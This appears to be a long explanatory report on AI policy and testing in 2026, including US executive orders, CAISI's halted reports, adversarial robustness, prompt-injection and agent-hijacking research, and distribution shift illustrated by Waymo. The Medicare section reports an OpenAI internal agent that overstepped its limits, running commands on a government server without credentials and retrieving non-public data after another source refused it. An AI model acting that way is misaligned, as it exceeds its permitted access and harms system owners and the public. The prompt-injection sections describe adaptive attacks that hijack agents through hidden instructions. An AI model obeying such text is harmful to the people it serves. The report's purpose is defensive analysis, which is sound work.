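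The White House acted much faster after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, in April 2026. At first, Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could look for security vulnerabilities, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. President Trump signed his order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, less than two months after the announcement.

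The order's voluntary scheme, which gives trusted partners early access to a new model so they can strengthen their defences, closely resembles what Anthropic had just done. The similarity and timing suggest, but do not prove, that Mythos influenced the order. If it did, the finding came from a company's work on its own model, and none of the research programmes or standards drafts played a part.

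Officials moved quickly but did not all agree. The White House postponed the signing, and an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine models before release, compared with up to 30 in the final order. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gizmodo. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Arguments over which office should be responsible continued after the president signed the order.

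The order also binds companies much less than it binds the government. The Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems had 30 days to prioritise defending their systems, and several agencies had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and patch vulnerabilities. But developers can decline to join the testing scheme. A mandatory scheme would probably have taken much longer because it would have needed clearer legal authority, perhaps from Congress.

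### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Anthropic chose to tell people about Mythos before its full release. Australia was affected when a company took longer to report a problem it had discovered.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

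Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
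| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator | 144 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the incident in its own records, then waited at least 29 more days before telling Services Australia. It wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency did not see the message for almost 36 hours.

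The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news between its own offices. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), examined why. It found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, and that the government had well-designed procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Technical staff checked and fixed the vulnerability as they would any other. Officials across government were unsure whether an AI agent made the incident new, so they did not consider early on what it meant for AI policy.

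The government says it has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. PM&C advised the government only to "consider" making companies disclose AI safety incidents within a set time. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers plan to go further, with a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government rapidly, breach safety and security obligations or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, asked where the government would find people with the skills to do them.

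On 10 July, an Australian minister indicated that new powers and stronger enforcement were under consideration, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a news summary on an Australian MP's website. The government learned of OpenAI's breach two months later. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the plan as a response to the breach, but the policy was already under way. The breach gave ministers a vivid example and probably made the plan tougher. Findings often have the most influence when a government is looking for a reason to act.

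The plan is not yet law. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that new laws would start in 2027. Until then, a company could take as long as OpenAI did to report a similar incident, unless an existing duty required it to report sooner.

### When politics matters more than findings

Unlike Australia's experience, the largest recent changes to American rules on government AI did not begin with evidence of a new problem. In March 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget issued M-24-10, a memorandum on civilian agencies' use of AI. The office replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, 73 days after President Trump took office. That was too little time for any body of research on AI failures to go from discovery to a new government-wide policy.

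NSM-25, the national security memorandum, remained in effect until June 2026, more than 16 months into the new presidency. In NSPM-11, the White House cites no test result, study or failure of an AI system as a reason for replacing it.

A recent dispute with a supplier did shape the text of NSPM-11. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, interprets the memorandum as an attempt to prevent another such dispute. The memorandum calls for several suppliers and a guarantee that no company can switch off a system the military depends on, which fits that interpretation well. The dispute taught officials about a supplier's bargaining power, but little about when an AI system gives wrong answers.

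An elected government is entitled to change its predecessor's priorities, and test results cannot settle how much risk is worth taking for faster adoption. But when a new government drops policies it dislikes, it can also lose useful lessons. In the civilian rules, M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 but still requires testing, impact assessments and monitoring for the most consequential systems. For national security systems, how much is kept depends on documents that NSPM-11 ordered but did not contain.

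### Did the documents due under NSPM-11 appear?

Four of those documents matter most for this subject. By early December 2026, none of them appeared to be public.

| Document | Who had to produce it | Due | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | The Pentagon | 3 September | None known |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget | 3 September | None known |
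| Joint strategy for managing AI risks and assuring systems | Defence and intelligence leaders | 3 October | None known; White House officials review it first |
| Standard TEVV methods | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | None known; some may be classified |

Officials may have met their deadlines even where no public version exists. The strategy and the testing methods had to go to White House officials for review before publication, and the deadline for the methods was for submitting them, not publishing them. Agencies may also be following a governance policy that they have not released. But outsiders, including most suppliers, cannot tell whether an unpublished document is late or is finished and being kept secret.

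The weapons directive is the most surprising of the four because the existing version is public. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that its definitions needed updating, at a time when people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly on the weapons themselves. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines for the new command, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo's target dates include those for nominating a commander and for guidance on careers in robotics. Vincent's report does not mention the directive.

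The Pentagon did issue its software instruction within days of the September deadline. The instruction requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to code that affects safety or security, and it requires Pentagon bodies to monitor how AI tools perform in use. It shows that the department can publish detailed rules on AI, but it does not fill the gap because it covers how people write software, not when a weapon may select a target.

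### The halt to published assessments

CAISI had been the main public source of government test results on advanced models. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the new executive order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the instruction on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and named Cairncross as one of the officials who gave it. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the decision intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful AI.

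The centre could still test models and share results inside the government, and its parent body has kept publishing on methods, including the draft on measuring uplift. But the public lost the centre's reports on what particular models can do.

The *Journal*'s sources attributed the halt to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That is a good reason to keep some results secret, but the centre's reports also covered cost, general ability and resistance to attack. The benefits agency could use figures on how easily hidden instructions hijack a model, and a supplier would have more reason to fix a weakness that customers knew about. Officials could have withheld the dangerous details and published the rest, as CAISI did by keeping some of its test tasks private.

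In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the centre was still not publishing its research. Two former officials had also said that the White House had asked staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its own offices, according to Associated Press reporting in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

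CAISSI was poorly placed to resist political pressure. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director alongside his main job.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the closer relationship argue that it could give a small organisation more prominence and perhaps more money. Both sides could be right. A finding about a dangerous model is more likely to change policy if the president's advisers hear it directly, and CAISSI's budget is only $10 million, so a powerful supporter could help increase it substantially.

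The critics have the better case on public trust. Once the White House can decide whether results are published, outsiders who see no warning about a model cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or were not allowed to report what they found. The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department and still publishes research, so closeness to political leaders need not prevent publication. CAISSI could answer much of the criticism by publishing results on a fixed schedule and explaining why it withheld anything.

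### The proposal for an independent clearinghouse

Some critics want to move part of the work out of the government's direct control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body to oversee private auditors of AI systems. Caroline Siegel Singh, one of the paper's two authors, is one of the critics the Associated Press quoted.

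At present, developers test their own models or choose an outside company to do it. An auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Under the proposal, the clearinghouse would set minimum standards and accredit auditors who met them. Developers who opted in would pay fees into the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. The industry would still fund the auditors, but they could not get more work by pleasing a developer.

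The authors prefer this to a new government tester partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They compare AI with cars, drugs and company accounts, where outsiders check companies' claims.

Developers could choose whether to join, so those with the worst results would have the most reason to stay out. Congress could address this by requiring audits, or agencies could agree to buy only audited models, which might be quicker. The clearinghouse would also remain a federal body, so a White House that could silence CAISSI might pressure whoever accredits the auditors.

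A good audit can change policy only if it reaches the people who write the rules. If an auditor found that a popular model followed instructions hidden in letters, the finding would help a benefits agency only if the agency could read the report and had a duty to act on it.

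## Inputs designed to make a system fail

If every agency read that auditor's report, they could reduce the danger from hidden instructions but not remove it, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions in the text it reads. Image-recognition systems have an older form of the same weakness. Researchers can describe that form mathematically and, within narrow limits, prove that a system resists it.

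### Pictures that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, usually in a way that would not mislead a person. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, described an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), an agency official warned that a sticker could make software misclassify a tank as a school bus.

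An image classifier turns the brightness of every pixel into a score for each possible label. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate whether making a pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the score of a wrong label. Changing one pixel this way has almost no effect, but a picture has thousands of pixels, and the small changes add up. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model's training, which is usually necessary to plant a backdoor.

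Developers can train a model to resist these changes. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper, sets a harder goal. The developer first defines a set *S* of changes that an attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255. Training then looks for

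min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, *δ* for the attacker's change and *L* for the loss. The inner part finds the change that does the most damage to a given model. The outer part chooses the model for which that worst damage is smallest.

Suppose model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on clean pictures, but only 0.05 after the worst allowed change. Using the same penalty as in TrojAI, −ln(*p*), its loss is 0.05 on clean pictures and 3.0 after the worst change. Model B gives 0.85 and 0.60, so its losses are 0.16 and 0.51. Ordinary training would select A, while robust training would select B, which is less accurate on clean pictures.

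Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large model, so developers train against the most damaging change a search can find in reasonable time, though a better search might find a more damaging one. The training also concentrates on changes in *S*, so a model that resists faint noise may still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

### What a certified radius guarantees

Randomised smoothing uses a proof instead of a search for successful attacks. The software adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common label. If a large majority of the noisy copies get the same label, a small deliberate alteration to the picture provably cannot change that result.

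The proof gives the certified radius, which is the size of change that the answer can withstand. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, a 2023 paper, states it as σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left.

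If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If *p* were 0.99, the radius would be about 1.16, and if *p* were 0.5, it would be zero. The size of an attacker's change, which is compared with the radius, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the picture's colour values.

A radius of 0.64 is small when brightness is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each value by only 0.0017, less than half the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. A sticker that turned a patch of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white would be a change of about 87, more than 130 times the radius, so the certificate would not cover it.

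The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. If the classifier mistakes a clean picture of a tank for a bus, smoothing can certify the mistake. Because the software estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) acknowledges.

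More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising σ from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius for correctly classified pictures from 0.34 to 1.80, but accuracy fell, so more pictures had no valid certificate. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. An agency must also run the classifier many times on every picture.

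Smoothing is an advance because it works on large image classifiers, which earlier methods of proof could not handle. But it is little help with a benefits claim, because people can write anything in a letter to the agency, so there is no small set of allowed changes to certify against.

### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. At the time, most defences worked only against the particular attacks their designers had in mind. DARPA's *GARD* page says the programme sought defences against broad categories of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and more realistic tests. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that the public could use four of its products:

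- Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run repeatable attacks on a defence;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, which began outside GARD and which the programme developed further;
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors;
- a self-study collection from Google Research, containing defences with known flaws for researchers to practise breaking.

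The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year, when the programme was due to wind down, and nothing for 2025. By March 2024, DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. Many research programmes stall at this transfer stage.

The same official said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences, but its best-documented products are for testing defences, and they did not solve the underlying problem. Budget documents from GARD's final year still described current defences as "brittle" and attributed this to weak testing and a focus on individual attacks. Researchers working on language models later repeated both mistakes.

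### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a website form that asks for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. The fix is for the website to send its own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

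Language models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, wherever that text came from. The claims assistant receives the agency's instructions, the benefit rules and the claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the letter and instruct the model to treat it only as evidence. But the markers and the instruction are also tokens in that sequence, and the model may not give them enough weight.

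In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. He compares a language model to a deputy who has authority to act but whom outsiders can always confuse. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can achieve.

The danger grows when the model is part of an agent. Hidden text can make an assistant that only gives advice produce a bad recommendation, but it may let an attacker use an agent's ability to send letters and open files. Researchers call this agent hijacking.

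### The January 2025 hijacking tests

CAISI, the American testing centre then called the AI Safety Institute, published an early government measurement of the problem, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, on 17 January 2025. Staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging service and a bank. In each scenario, an agent has a legitimate task but comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

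The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the American and British institutes then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. When they tried these attacks on other office tasks they had held back, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system in advance.

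An agency that relied on the first figure would have thought its agent resisted about nine in ten attacks. Both tests used the same model and differed only in how much effort the attackers made.

The testers also examined five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. File theft succeeded less often than some of the other tasks but would do much more harm, so an average across tasks can obscure the most important result.

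### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each hostile claim has a 2% chance of steering the claims assistant. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

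Cutting an attack's success rate from 2% to 0.5% means an attacker needs about four times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may deter someone who has to file each claim under a different name, but not someone who can send thousands of emails at no cost.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones often aren't. In the January 2025 tests, if each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would have succeeded almost every time. The actual rate was 80%, which suggests that some attacks failed however often the testers repeated them. A fraudster who sends the same letter 50 times may therefore do worse than the formula predicts, though one who learns from each failure may do much better.

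Repeated attempts also give the agency more chances to catch the fraudster. Suppose it detects one hostile claim in ten, whether or not the hidden text works, and then stops the fraudster from filing any more. The fraudster's chance of succeeding before being caught falls from 64% to about 15%. David C recommends logging enough of a system's activity to spot failed attempts, since attackers usually need to refine their methods.

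### Two public competitions

Governments have also helped run contests in which the public attacks AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025, with UK AISI among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. The British and American institutes coordinated the judging.

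More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers made every model break its rules. Attacks hidden in outside data, such as documents, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The benefits agency's uploaded letters therefore probably need more protection than its chat window. The researchers found little connection between a model's size or ability and its resistance to attack, so buying a more capable model would not have been a reliable defence.

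In a later contest, attackers also had to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

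These rates do not predict how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. But the large gap between the best and worst models is useful to a buyer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. A fraudster could therefore practise on a resistant model before attacking an agency that uses a weaker one.

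### Defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, many published defences appeared to stop nearly all attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 of these defences, each designed to stop either prompt injection or jailbreaking. The designers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants.

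| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks on examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks so that it learns to resist them | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a second model to detect and block suspicious text | 71% for one filter, above 90% for three others |
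| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% for one, or 95% when attackers knew its design |

The two prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, and one of the training defences had let through 2%. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

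The team assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, that they could see a filter's confidence score. A fraudster may have neither. The percentages also come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. But they are strong evidence that a low score against a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how a defence would perform against a determined attacker. None of the 12 defences worked by restricting what an agent could do.

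### Measurements from 2026

Models have since become much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan contests now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team then built a stronger attacker of 16 AI agents that shared notes and refined one another's attempts, and tested it on 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each.

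Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, withstood them in only 1%. The attacking agents in these tests also ran on Argon. When the agents ran on weaker models instead, Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in more than 96% of scenarios. Better models may therefore help both attackers and defenders, and an agency that keeps an old model will face attackers using newer ones.

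In some ways, the scenarios were harder on the model than real use would be. Google had switched off the protections outside the model, and the attackers got a score after every attempt, whereas a benefits claimant might wait weeks for a decision. Most of the attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model may be less likely to refuse than an obvious crime.

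In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with hostile instructions that a web-browsing agent had come across on real websites. Unchanged, these instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When software rewrote the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant. Attackers succeeded in 41% of the tasks where they aimed to change its answer, but in only 8% of those where they aimed to make it take an action, such as altering a file.

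Some of the alarming figures in this field are wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of how the agent used it. The program reported a success rate of 21.7%, when the true rate was 1.2%. In another case, a model's reported rate of 62.8% fell to zero after the researchers corrected several errors. Kurakin and colleagues avoided the scoring program's mistake by counting an attack as successful only if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted.

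### What each defence costs

Stronger instructions to the model are the cheapest defence. *INFUSE* (2026), which covered 19 models and 41,824 attacks, found them the most effective single measure it tried. Their effect on the agent's usefulness varied between models, so an agency would need to repeat its ordinary accuracy tests after adding them. They do not guarantee protection, because the model can still fail to follow them.

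Training can make models more robust if the attacks keep changing. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, only training that continually searches for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied a version of this min-max approach to language models, training an automated attacker and using it to make GPT-5.6 highly robust. OpenAI trained the attacker less on images and on attacks spread over several messages, so there may be more weaknesses in those areas.

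Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Training costs the benefits agency little directly, but the agency depends on the supplier to do it well.

Filters disrupt normal work more because they also stop harmless text. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of hostile web pages but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5%, but missed at least a fifth of the attacks. If GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate were the same for benefit claims, the agency would have to check about 28,000 honest claims a year by hand. A small detector the team trained for this purpose did better, wrongly flagging 1% to 7% of pages, though its training and test pages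 came from the same collection.

Asking the assistant to spot and ignore hostile instructions is not enough. In about 74% of cases where a model followed a hostile instruction, the same model had recognised the attack in a separate test. Filters that block particular phrases are weaker still, because attackers can rephrase. Removing hidden text from uploads stops only that method, and a claimant can put the same words in plain view on page 30 of a medical report.

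Limited permissions can provide a guarantee if ordinary software, rather than the language model, enforces them. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, it should have no more permissions than that person. While reading a claimant's letter, the claims assistant could then open only that claimant's file, so no wording in the letter could make it reveal another person's medical history. It also couldn't compare the claim with similar ones to look for fraud. The Record reported that the rule's proposer accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

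*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out stricter ways to build an agent, so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. The benefits agency could have one model read each letter and fill in a fixed form, with boxes for dates, amounts and a diagnosis code. Ordinary software would check the entries and apply the payment rules, and no model that had read a letter could send a message or release money.

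This design protects the agency's systems even if the reading model is completely fooled. However, the agency gives up a flexible assistant that can handle any request, and the form may have no box for the unusual circumstance that makes someone eligible. The design also restricts only what the agent does and doesn't ensure that the information is true. Hidden text could still make the model enter an income of zero, so the agency would have to check that figure against tax records before paying.

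## Unfamiliar conditions and rare failures

Checking a claimant's income against tax records also catches accidental mistakes. The claims assistant can make these because claims have changed since the agency tested it, or because an unusual claim is unlike any in the test.

### Three ways the cases can change

Distribution shift has three main kinds. In the table, *x* is the contents of a claim and *y* is the right decision on it. In each example, the assistant stays the same and its error rate starts at 4%.

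| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(*x*) | Handwritten claims rise from 10% of the total to 30% | 6% |
| Label shift | How often each right answer occurs, P(*y*) | The share of claimants who qualify falls from 60% to 30% | 5.5% |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input, P(*y* given *x*) | The legislature lowers the savings limit from $16,000 to $10,000 | About 7% |

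In the handwriting example, suppose the assistant is wrong on 3% of typed claims and 13% of handwritten ones. If 10% of claims are handwritten, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13%, or 4%. If 30% are handwritten, it is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 13%, or 6%. This calculation is called reweighting, and an agency that knows the new mix can do it without running another test. But a test of 1,000 claims would have included only about 100 handwritten ones, so the 13% is uncertain. Reweighting also can't estimate the error rate for a new form that wasn't in the test.

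Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, makes a similar calculation with real data. It estimates that human drivers in the areas where its cars operate have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A benchmark from one city would be badly wrong in the other, so the company weights the human crash rate by how much its own cars drive in each area. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. Its results also provide no evidence about driving in snow, since its cities get hardly any.

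In the label shift example, the assistant is wrong on 2% of people who qualify and 7% of people who don't. If an advertising campaign attracts many applicants who don't qualify, the overall error rate rises even though the rate for each group stays the same.

Concept shift is usually the hardest to correct. Suppose 3% of claimants have savings between $10,000 and $16,000. The assistant was right to approve most of them under the old limit, but approving them is wrong under the new one. The old test answers for those claims are wrong too, so experts have to decide them again before anyone can measure how much the assistant's accuracy has fallen. A new benefit could cause all three kinds of shift at once.

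### How many trials a rare failure needs

Some failures are so serious that even a low rate matters. Suppose the agency fears that the assistant will mix up two claimants' medical records, and it runs *n* test claims without seeing this happen. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

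| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Serious failures a year at that rate, in 200,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But an agency that wants evidence of a rate below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is a year and a half's worth of claims. At 10 minutes each, checking them would take one caseworker 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. A single failure during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

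The same problem affects organisations with far more data. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company says this is still too few miles to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose the assistant mixes up records only when two claimants share a name, which affects 2,000 claims a year. Then 3,000 trials on such claims without a mix-up would lower the upper bound from 200 mix-ups a year to about two. This works only if the agency is right about the cause. If mix-ups also happen when a scanner joins two letters into one file, those 3,000 trials provide no evidence about them.

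### Why real cases are seldom independent

The 3/*n* bound holds only for independent trials, as does the error range for a set of cyber tasks. Real claims arrive in batches from the same office, on the same form and through the same scanner, so a fault that affects one claim is likely to affect others in the same batch.

Statisticians allow for this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 when cases in a group are independent and 1 when they all succeed or fail together. If each group has *m* cases, *n* trials give roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 test claims come from 100 offices, 30 from each, and *ρ* is 0.1. They are then equivalent to only about 770 independent claims, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.39%, or about 780 serious failures a year.

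Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in clusters in the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes one such entry on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. In April, the cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix. In May, they drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, either because they did not recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

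A closure that confuses one car can confuse every similar car that reaches it. A fleet could therefore drive for weeks without a failure and then have several in a day. An analyst who treated the 13 entries as independent would be too confident about how often to expect another failure.

### Waymo's good average and its trouble with closures

On average, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

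The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the institute found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers there, but 76% lower in Phoenix. Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest in any city. The analyses cover different mileage and produce very different crash rates, so both may be right, but a regulator would need to know which crashes each one counted.

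Waymo restricted freeway driving after the spring incidents, then updated its software so that the cars would better recognise construction zones and slow down in them. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update. In November, three cars entered an active closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

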